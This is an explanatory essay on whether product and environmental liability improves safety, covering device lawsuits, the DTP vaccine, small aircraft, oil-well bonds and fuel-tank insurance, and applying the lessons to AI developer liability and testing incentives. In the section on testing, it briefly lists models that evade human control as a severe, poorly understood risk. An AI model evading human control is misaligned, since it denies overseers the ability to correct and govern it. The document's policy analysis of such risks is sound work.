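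The companies still introduced other types of device and kept patenting, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Devices that came out during and after litigation also had fewer reported deaths and injuries. The study had no data on how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain some of this difference.

Part of the delay looks defensive. New devices returned only after the litigation ended, however long it took, which suggests that companies were waiting for the lawsuits to finish more than for better engineering. A redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the original was defective, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before making one. Patients may keep receiving the older device because its maker is afraid to improve it.

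Courts may also favour familiar dangers over new ones. Galasso and Luo describe an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A company that expects this has less reason to replace a dangerous product with a safer but unfamiliar one.

### When suppliers withdrew from medical implants

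Liability damaged innovation much more when it fell on companies that earned little from the risky product. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied the polymers for many medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients sued DuPont, which had the money to pay them. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

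Suppliers responded by refusing to sell to implant makers of all kinds. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) estimated that patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the fall was in products such as heart valves and replacement joints. American inventors also cut back relative to foreign ones, who had better access to other suppliers. This makes it unlikely that patients had simply lost interest in implants. Polymer research didn't suffer, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business.

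Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to protect suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract any benefit the suppliers' withdrawal had in preventing product failures.

### Safer scanners without a change in liability

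Companies may also make products safer because customers demand it. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The hospital had set the scanner incorrectly. Over the next two years, the *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents on ways to reduce or control radiation rose by about 110% relative to other patents on the same kinds of machine, and by 36% to 87% relative to other medical technologies. Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30%, and nearly all of that increase came from devices whose applications mentioned the radiation dose.

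No change in liability rules explains this, and regulation explains only part of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended simple improvements such as dose displays and warnings. Manufacturers added these and also revived a method of constructing images that could cut the dose by up to 90%. They had shelved it in the 1970s because it needed too much computing power, and even after 2009 it was slower than the usual method and produced images that radiologists had to learn to read. No regulator had asked for the method, but hospitals wanted it, and some advertised it to patients.

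Fear of lawsuits may still have contributed. Hospital managers buy safer scanners partly to avoid paying for accidents, and bad publicity makes lawsuits more likely. The study therefore shows that manufacturers can respond strongly without new liability rules, but they might have responded less strongly if there had been no liability at all.

CT patients worried about their own radiation exposure, and hospitals competed for those patients. Customers of an AI company have less reason to pay for a safeguard that mostly protects strangers. Publicity about a near miss could still make them demand the safeguard, especially if they thought they might be among the victims.

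### How lawsuits emptied the market for a vaccine

In April 1982, a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary that blamed brain damage on the whooping cough part of DTP, a childhood vaccine that also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. Families had filed nine product liability suits against the vaccine's manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

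Two of the three domestic manufacturers of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccine left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, health officials had to ask doctors to postpone booster doses. The price of a dose rose from about 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, about $8 of which covered liability.

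The whooping cough vaccine was less dangerous than plaintiffs claimed. It often caused fever and sometimes seizures, but later research cast doubt on the claim that it caused lasting brain damage. In 2006, Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients with brain damage attributed to the vaccine and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. Going without the vaccine was clearly dangerous. Japan suspended vaccination in 1975 in response to two deaths, and many parents still avoided the vaccine after the program resumed. In 1979, the country had about 13,000 cases of whooping cough and 41 deaths.

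Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families apply first to a federal compensation programme, where they don't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose, originally $4.56 for DTP, pays for the awards. Manufacturers thus exchanged an unpredictable cost for a predictable one that still reflected how dangerous people thought each vaccine was. Families may reject the programme's decision and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't claim a vaccine should have had a safer design.

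Supply recovered and prices fell. Galasso and Luo note that Amy Finkelstein found a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines after three policies made existing vaccines more profitable. One was the protection from lawsuits, but the other two increased demand for vaccines directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

A safer whooping cough vaccine eventually replaced the old one. Japan had used it since 1981, but American regulators approved it for older children only in 1991 and for infants in 1996. Years of lawsuits had not brought it to the United States quickly, and it still arrived after manufacturers gained protection from them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Bruesewitz*, nevertheless worried that nobody would make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. Her worry is reasonable, because regulators decide whether a vaccine is safe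 enough to sell but don't usually require its maker to develop a better one.

### Small aircraft and the 1994 Act

*Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez 2005) recounts that American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Over roughly the same period, the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million a year to more than $200 million, or from about $1,300 for each aircraft sold in 1978 to around $200,000 by the early 1990s. Cessna, the largest manufacturer of piston-engine planes, stopped making them in 1986, and its rival Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

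Many of the lawsuits had little to do with how safely the companies built their planes. Another manufacturer, Beech, studied 203 crashes over four years and reported that government investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect. Victims and their families sued over many of the crashes anyway. Beech won most of the cases but spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Investigators can miss defects, and Beech conducted the study itself. But if a manufacturer pays half a million dollars whether or not its plane was defective, it gains less from building a safer one.

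Lawsuits were probably not the only reason Cessna closed its production lines, although its chairman called them the "sole reason." AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) puts the industry's deliveries at about 2,500 in 1985, so sales had already fallen by more than 80% before Cessna stopped. Recession and high interest rates had hurt demand in the early 1980s, and buyers could choose from thousands of durable used planes. Closing the lines also didn't free Cessna from liability for planes it had already sold. It kept spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane.

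Liability probably made the slump worse. By one estimate, it added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of a new plane, and a buyer could avoid much of this by choosing a used one. Each new plane also exposed the manufacturer to lawsuits for decades.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period. The Act still allowed lawsuits against manufacturers that had concealed safety information from regulators, and lawsuits over harm to people who were not aboard, such as people on the ground. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners, reported that 93% of members surveyed were willing to give up their right to sue over older aircraft.

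Cessna announced its return to piston-engine planes on the day President Clinton signed the Act, and Piper emerged from bankruptcy. By 2000, shipments had tripled to 2,816 but were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* reported that government auditors considered the Act the "most significant contributor" to the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and the growing popularity of shared aircraft ownership.

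Planes became less likely to have accidents once their owners could no longer sue the manufacturer over a crash. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied planes as they turned 18, when owners lost this right but the planes' design stayed the same. Owners then flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. According to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the published version of the study estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, and attributed this largely to people flying modestly less and changing the kind of flying they did.

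This is good evidence that users take more care when they can't sue, but not that manufacturers design equally safe planes without liability. The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, and they remain liable for the first 18 years of every new plane's life. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of damages due in 19 years costs a manufacturer only 16 cents today, so removing that liability should hardly affect its designs. The Act worked well because it removed expensive lawsuits that did little to improve new aircraft.

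An AI company's business customers might likewise take more care if they bore more of the losses, but bystanders can do little to protect themselves from an engineered pandemic.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubted that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. Companies already want to avoid accidents that drive away customers, and regulators already set safety standards. Studies of small aircraft, cars and the DTP vaccine found little evidence that liability had made these products safer. Injured people often have insurance that pays at least some of their losses. Legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive through lawsuits.

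If victims of a product receive $100 million a year, lawsuits over it consume roughly another $100 million. The payments move money from one group to another, but the legal costs are a loss to society. Liability is worthwhile only if its benefits, such as fewer accidents and better compensation, exceed those legal costs.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few selected studies. They also thought that comparing costs with benefits left out much of the law's purpose, which is to let people hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them. On this view, even a lawsuit that prevents no future accidents can be worth having, because the victim is entitled to it.

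More data will not settle this disagreement about justice, but it might settle the one about safety. The scanner study supports Polinsky and Shavell, since manufacturers responded to worried customers without any new liability. The study of device lawsuits supports their critics, since medical devices seem to have become safer after litigation even though they are among the most closely regulated products in America. Lawsuits can also strengthen the pressure from customers and regulators by uncovering documents they would not otherwise see.

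Regulators may still be better than courts at judging designs. Viscusi (1991), in *Product and Occupational Liability*, thought courts were too ambitious in judging designs and preferred to leave the task to agencies. American law does so for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices became less common afterwards and that the remaining ones no longer held back new products.

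Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning supports liability more strongly when AI might cause a catastrophe, because liability adds more where market pressure and regulation are both weak. Most of the victims would not be customers, so they could not punish the company by buying from someone else. No American agency reviews frontier models as thoroughly as the FDA reviews a heart valve. Their doubts about liability are more convincing for everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, because customers can notice these and switch to a competitor.

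### Have innovative technologies usually escaped liability?

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative technologies "very often" have limited exposure to tort liability. He feared that extending this liability to software could bring the industry's dynamism to a halt. The technologies he cited as examples were protected from liability in very different ways.

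| Ball's example | Protection | Liability that remained |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Federal immunity from nearly all injury claims | Wilful misconduct |
| SpaceX launches | Government help with very large claims; the parties to a launch waive claims against each other | Claims by bystanders, which the company must insure against |
| Mobile phone towers | Local governments can't block a tower over radio emissions that meet federal limits | Ordinary accidents, such as a falling tower |
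| Social media | Immunity for what users post | Some claims about the platform's own design |
| Ride-hailing | Companies classify drivers as independent contractors | Crashes, for which most states require substantial insurance |
| Software | Contracts that disclaim liability; courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss | Physical injury to people who signed no contract |

The vaccines fit his claim best. Manufacturers might well have hesitated to vaccinate hundreds of millions of people within a year if every recipient could sue. But governments also paid for research and ordered doses in advance, and regulators required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Immunity was only one part of the arrangement, and other institutions did much of the safety checking.

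A stranger whose house is destroyed by a SpaceX rocket can sue, although Ball calls the rule for SpaceX a waiver. This example supports compulsory insurance more than immunity. The protection for phone towers mostly limits local planning decisions. Social media companies are immune from liability for hosting other people's words, but in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Ball himself cites that case as a weakening of software's protection from liability.

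Software is his most important example, and it did grow quickly with little liability. But most software failures only waste users' time or lose them money, while AI systems that diagnose patients or control machinery can injure people, so the history of word processors is a poor guide to how those systems would fare.

A list of successes also can't show that protection caused them. Cars, passenger jets, prescription drugs and medical devices all developed rapidly while their makers faced lawsuits. Federal law has limited the nuclear power industry's liability since 1957, but American companies have built few reactors in recent decades. Congress may also be more willing to protect an industry that already looks valuable, so innovation may lead to protection as well as result from it. Ball is right that liability can suppress a useful technology, as it did with implants, but his examples don't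 show that innovation usually depends on protection from it.

He also concedes that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If so, the threat of paying for a catastrophe is also unlikely to stop them from releasing a model.

### What a frontier developer would do

Liability is unlikely to make a developer abandon frontier AI if it expects large profits. The vaccine maker Lederle faced potential liability of 200 times its annual vaccine sales. OpenAI was taking in about $10 billion a quarter in late 2026, or $40 billion a year, so it would have to face claims of about $8 trillion to reach the same ratio. Even then, it could lose no more than the company is worth, so a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy would hardly deter it from releasing a model that might earn billions.

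Companies can also stay in a market more easily when their product has few substitutes. Doctors kept buying the DTP vaccine when its price rose a hundredfold because they had no good alternative, whereas people who wanted a plane could buy a used one. If American courts held every leading AI developer to the same standard, each could pass much of the cost of liability on to its customers. This would be harder for simple tasks that a free model can perform, particularly a model from a foreign company that American plaintiffs can't reach.

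A frontier developer is more likely to withdraw from particular uses, as DuPont did. It sells the same model to thousands of businesses and may earn little from some of the riskiest ones. Suppose a medical start-up pays $2 million a year for access and uses the model in a way that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damages. If that happened, the start-up would go bankrupt and patients would sue the developer, whose expected loss is therefore $5 million a year. The developer would refuse to supply the start-up even if the service was worth $50 million a year to patients. Galasso and Luo expect this problem in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that build on a large supplier's product are small.

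Congress solved the problem for implants by exempting suppliers, but a similar exemption would suit AI less well. DuPont sold a raw material and left the implant maker to test it. A frontier developer trains the model, decides which requests the model refuses and can often monitor how customers use it. Exempting the developer would remove liability from the company that is often best able to prevent the harm.

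Liability could also lead developers to invent safer models, but probably only for some kinds of danger. Device makers did more safety research while thousands of injured patients were suing them over a known problem. Lawsuits over chatbot injuries can create the same pressure. But nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so research on preventing one depends on how seriously managers take a loss they have never seen.

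## Has liability reduced spills, leaks and other large industrial harms?

Oil wells, fuel tanks and chemical plants mostly endanger people who are not their owners' customers, so customers put little pressure on careless owners and the threat of liability matters more.

Pollution also resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than malpractice does. The harm can exceed the value of everything the company owns. Causes are hard to trace, because fuel seeps away underground and some diseases appear decades after workers were exposed. By then the company may be bankrupt or may have moved the dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

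Superfund, a 1980 law, makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The average cleanup costs $43 million, according to *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021). The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

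### Strict liability and the size of the polluter

Many American states have their own versions of Superfund, but only some impose strict liability. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used this variation to study accidental releases of toxic chemicals. They found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. But in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Alberini and Austin suggest that small firms there may have specialised in riskier processes, which would make sense if they had less to lose.

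States choose whether to adopt strict liability, which makes its effect hard to isolate. States with serious pollution problems may be more likely to adopt it, which would hide some of its benefit. States that adopt it may also inspect factories more often, which would exaggerate the benefit. An earlier study, Alberini and Austin's *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), found no effect for some chemicals.

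Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that large companies were handing dangerous work to small ones. For example, a manufacturer might hire a small contractor to handle a chemical that causes cancer after 20 years. The contractor may have closed long before anyone falls ill, and the manufacturer's assets may be safe. They analysed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed, and linked the changes to the rate at which small corporations entered hazardous industries.

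Liability can change the size at which a company is most efficient, which can make room for new small firms even if all of them could pay their victims. An increase in small firms therefore doesn't prove that anyone was escaping liability. Alberini and Austin also found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability, even though small firms were associated with more releases.

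Both studies suggest that liability reduces harm when the polluter can be made to pay, and otherwise moves the hazard to companies with little to lose. Sudden rule changes test this idea better, because they altered how much a polluter could lose while its wells, plants or tanks stayed the same.

### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

The owner of an exhausted oil well is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater or release methane. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state has to deal with it. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond, under which an insurer or bank pays the state if the operator doesn't clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers base their prices on an operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

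Operators had to comply with the bond requirement when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose their deadline. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare the output of operators that already had a bond with that of operators that didn't need one yet.

The table shows the percentage of operators that left the industry in each year, which runs from March to February.

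| Size of operator | 2001, before the bonds | 2002, as the bonds took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Many small operators left, while the change barely affected the largest. The small operators that stayed produced about 5% less oil and gas once they had a bond. Small operators transferred some of their best sites to other companies instead of abandoning them. Those in the smallest three-fifths transferred 12.8% of their high-quality leases that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years.

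Operators leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the change and about three a month afterwards. Boomhower estimates that the number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65% and violations of water protection rules by about 25%. Small drillers accounted for the fall in violations. Blowouts, in which a crew loses control of a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% after he allowed for trends in neighbouring Louisiana.

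The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so he used statewide totals. He also counted from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to post a bond. Operators may have been preparing for the new law, but something else may have changed too. He checked the other rules Texas introduced in those two years and found them mostly procedural.

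The withdrawal of small drillers after the bond requirement looks much more like caution than a loss of useful companies. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does roughly $120,000 of damage, mostly from the risk to groundwater, though he warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. By that estimate, preventing 13 orphan wells a month is worth about $19 million a year. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped altogether was expensive, and its cost to society may have exceeded its value.

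### The Supreme Court protects parent companies

Texas made it harder for polluters to avoid paying, but the Supreme Court made it easier for some parent companies in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The Court had to decide when a parent must pay to clean up a site that its insolvent subsidiary had polluted. Seven of the eleven regional appeals courts had been willing to make the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some regions if it merely had the power to. The other four required misconduct, such as using the subsidiary to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held parents liable only if they had abused the corporate form or had themselves operated the polluting facility.

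The ruling therefore changed the law in some regions but changed it little in others. Akey and Appel compared plants in both groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, including plants with the same parent. Plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. The increase was about 17% for plants with listed parents, and it was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents were most likely to benefit from the ruling.

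Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in public attitudes probably doesn't explain the result. Investors also seem to have understood that the case could benefit parent companies. Shares in those with the most to gain rose by around 1% relative to others after the oral arguments, but did not react to the decision itself.

The affected plants became 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment, but they did not produce more or hire more workers. The ruling therefore affected how carefully companies worked but not how much they did. The extra pollution suggests that the abandoned improvements would have reduced pollution, but it doesn't show that every one would have been worth its cost.

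The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because companies report their own emissions to the EPA. An average percentage change is also hard to interpret when nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. Pounds of waste are an imperfect measure of harm, but pollution from chemicals known to injure people increased about as much as pollution from the others.

Federal regulations on toxic waste disposal applied to working plants throughout the period. Liability still seems to have had some effect beyond that of the regulations, perhaps because regulators could not watch every plant, although Polinsky and Shavell have doubts about liability where regulators already supervise safety.

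### Insurers put a price on leaking fuel tanks

A petrol station's underground tanks can leak unnoticed for a long time, and cleaning up the groundwater can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether the tank was new or rusting, and fuel taxes paid for the rest.

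Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Owners in all three states had to be covered throughout, so *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) could study the effect of tying the price of cover to risk.

In 1997, private insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 a year to cover a station with three new fibreglass tanks. For a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer quoted $3,800, another quoted $5,610 and a third refused to cover them. A new double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value at the time of purchase, so an owner who cared only about profit would buy the safer tank.

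| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards for tanks were becoming stricter, but they fell most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that, compared with Illinois, Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks over eight years, saving some $400 million in cleanup costs. This estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more to eliminate. If Michigan's leaks would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as those in Illinois, the change in insurance would still account for about 2,000 fewer leaks.

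Michigan's owners achieved this without closing more stations. The proportion of facilities in use fell by 56 percentage points between 1990 and 2003, compared with 57 in Illinois. Owners may have replaced their worst tanks sooner, or the leakiest stations may have been more likely to close. Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because failing to report a suspected leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors would probably find the leak when the owner replaced the tank or sold the site.

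Insurance worked here partly because the alternatives were weak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that small tank owners can escape a fine after a leak by declaring bankruptcy, and that companies ignore orders to manage their risks properly. An insurer collects its premium before a leak, while the owner still has money.

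### Why wells still end up with owners who can't pay

The Texas bonds did not end the problem of orphan wells, partly because they are too small. Operators that post a bond for each well pay $2 per foot of depth, Oil & Gas Watch reports, but the state estimated in 2024 that plugging costs about $16 per foot. In 2021 the federal government pledged $4.7 billion to help states clean up orphan wells, including more than $300 million for Texas, according to Mother Jones (2025).

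Suppose a well 5,000 feet deep can still earn $30,000 but will cost $80,000 to plug. A solvent owner expects to lose $50,000. A company with no other assets could buy the well, collect the $30,000, forfeit its $10,000 bond and go bankrupt, leaving its owners $20,000 ahead. If the law releases the seller from liability for plugging, the sale makes the two companies $70,000 better off together. The public loses that $70,000, because it pays $80,000 to plug the well and gets only the $10,000 bond.

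*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines sales among hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left are especially likely to be sold, usually to a smaller company. Five years after a sale, idle wells are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that stayed with the same operator, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

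Some of these sales may be useful. A small operator with lower costs can keep an old well profitable after a large company would have given up on it, and wells sold to small firms are more likely to keep producing. The wells that companies sell may also differ from the ones they keep. But continued production can't explain why so many idle wells stay unplugged, which is most likely when a small firm owns them. This is the most direct evidence that hazards tend to end up with companies that can't pay for them.

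Once a hazard belongs to such a company, regulators may be reluctant to act. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes owners of wells and mines with cleanup obligations so large that enforcement could push the owners into liquidation. The state would then inherit the sites, so it leaves the owners alone. In an interview with Resources for the Future, Armitage suggested requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, when its owner can still afford them.

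### Where an AI hazard might move

These harms were all familiar. Thousands of tanks had leaked before Michigan changed its insurance, so insurers knew that old steel corrodes, and engineers knew how to build a better tank. Even blowouts happen often enough to count. None of the studies covers a harm that had never happened before, so they don't show whether liability would make a company search for an unknown danger or choose the right precaution against it. They are better evidence on the narrower question of what companies do when they expect someone else to pay.

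The evidence gives some reason to expect that liability would make a large AI developer careful about harms it could pay for. The largest Texas drillers barely changed when the state began requiring bonds, presumably because they already had enough to lose. A company like Alphabet would be in a similar position if its model caused a $1 billion accident, but not if the accident cost trillions.

Small firms can't afford to train a frontier model, so the hazard is more likely to shift to them when a model is adapted or put to a risky use. For example, a large developer could sell access to a start-up with few assets and let the start-up run an automated laboratory. Whether this happens depends on whether victims could still sue the developer. DuPont stopped supplying implant makers because patients could sue it when the implant makers went bankrupt. Companies selling oil wells often don't have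 to worry about such lawsuits, so they go ahead with the sale. If courts hold only the start-up responsible, AI developers are likely to do the same.

A developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary. *Bestfoods* interpreted Superfund and would not govern an ordinary negligence claim over AI, but the pollution that followed the decision shows how companies may respond when the law protects them from their subsidiaries' liabilities. The parent would be least protected if the subsidiary trained frontier models, because the two would probably share staff, computers and software, and a victim could argue that the parent's own employees had been careless. It would be better protected if the subsidiary were managed separately and only licensed the parent's model to control factory robots.

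The parent company might also escape liability if the government depended on its models and was afraid to bankrupt it, much as Texas might be afraid to bankrupt the owner of a thousand wells. Trout calls the general problem "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects a government rescue.

Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A person who uses one to cause a disaster is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage, and victims may never identify them. Victims could sue the developer, but they would have to prove that releasing the model was careless and that the disaster would not have happened without that particular model. If courts made it much easier to sue companies that run models on their own servers, some dangerous uses would move to downloaded models, where nobody monitors requests.

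Texas can inspect a well and refuse a licence to an operator without a bond, but no government can do this for every copy of an open model on a private computer. The developer can't recall those copies if it discovers a flaw, either. Armitage's advice to secure the money at the start therefore applies even more strongly to open models, because asking for it is no longer practical once the developer has published them.

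## Does the threat of lawsuits make companies look for dangers or avoid knowing about them?

Owners of old fuel tanks knew that steel corrodes, but an AI developer often has to look for dangers before it can prevent them. A plaintiff can later use what the developer finds against it, so the threat of a lawsuit may be a reason not to look.

Ramakrishnan's argument starts from the fact that testing produces documents. If the product later injures someone, the victim's lawyers can obtain those documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A test result showing that a model can cause a certain kind of harm helps the victim prove causation. An email showing that managers had read the result helps prove negligence and may justify punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has no such documents to hand over. The same problem has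 arisen with toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan cites Margaret Berger, who explained in 1997 why a company might rationally conclude that it was "not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose."

### When ignorance pays

A developer that finds a danger can fix it, so testing doesn't always raise its legal bill. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal whether a new model has a dangerous flaw. The model has a 10% chance of having the flaw, and a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Victims have a 20% chance of winning in court if the developer hasn't run the test and a 60% chance if it has, because they can use its own records against it. Fixing the flaw costs $5 million. The table compares a fix that removes the danger with one that only halves it.

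| | No test | Test, with a complete fix | Test, with a partial fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected cost to society | $10m | $1.5m | $6.5m |
| Developer's expected cost | $2m | $1.5m | $4.5m |

The test benefits society whether the fix is complete or partial, but it benefits the developer only if the fix is complete. With a partial fix, the test would save society $3.5 million but cost the developer an extra $2.5 million, before any punitive damages.

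Liability therefore discourages testing most when the test might reveal a danger that nobody knows how to remove. Many of the worst dangers from AI may be like this. Ramakrishnan's examples of severe risks that are not yet well understood include models that evade human control and models that help people make biological weapons.

Courts can make ignorance less attractive by holding companies liable for it. If victims of the untested model won half the time, the developer would expect to pay $5 million if it skipped the test, so it would prefer to run it. The law already partly does this, since a manufacturer can be liable for a danger it should have known about, as in *Feldman*. But the victim has to show what a reasonable test would have found, which is hard when nobody ran one.

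### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Strict liability makes a company pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but whether this solves the problem depends on why victims lose. If they lose only because they can't prove negligence, they would always win under strict liability. The developer would then pay $10 million without the test and $6.5 million with it, even if the fix were partial, so it would run the test. But if victims lose because they can't prove that the model caused their injuries, the test records would still raise their chance of winning from 20% to 60%, and the developer would still avoid the test.

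Ramakrishnan adds that even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a danger would cost it money, because juries could award punitive damages and more money for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but compensatory damages alone may deter too little.

He also worries that strict liability would give developers a reason to let people download their models, which is more dangerous than keeping the models on the developers' own servers. If a criminal uses a model for a cyberattack, logs on the developer's servers might prove it, but the developer has no such logs for a downloaded model. Under negligence, a jury might condemn the choice to release a model for download, but strict liability provides no such deterrent. For now, this incentive is probably weak for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their money by selling access to models on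 servers they control.

### Who else could find the danger?

In other dangerous industries, companies may have to look for dangers even if they would rather not know about them. American regulators can require chemical companies to test their products, and can investigate carmakers and order recalls. Ramakrishnan points out that AI developers face no comparable regime, so they have less reason to test despite the legal risk.

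If an AI developer decides not to investigate a danger, nobody else may do so, because outsiders can't easily do the work themselves. A university could study asbestos without a manufacturer's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can test its unreleased model unless the company agrees. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many of them still have a financial stake in their old employers. These organisations also depend on the developers' cooperation, so they have a reason not to offend the developers.

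### Do jurors punish companies for weighing lives against costs?

The case for staying ignorant of dangers assumes that jurors will hold a company's knowledge against it. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested a version of this assumption on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. He asked them about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the participants decided whether to add punitive damages. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarises the results of this study and a smaller follow-up.

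| What the carmaker had done | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | $1m |
| An analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5m |
| An analysis valuing a life at $3m, as the car safety regulator did | No fewer | $10m |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3m |
| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made cars safer (sequel) | 76% | $1m |

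When the company put a higher value on its customers' lives, the participants punished it more. Viscusi suspects that they treated the company's figure as a minimum for the award to exceed. Explaining why companies do such analyses brought the median award down to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis.

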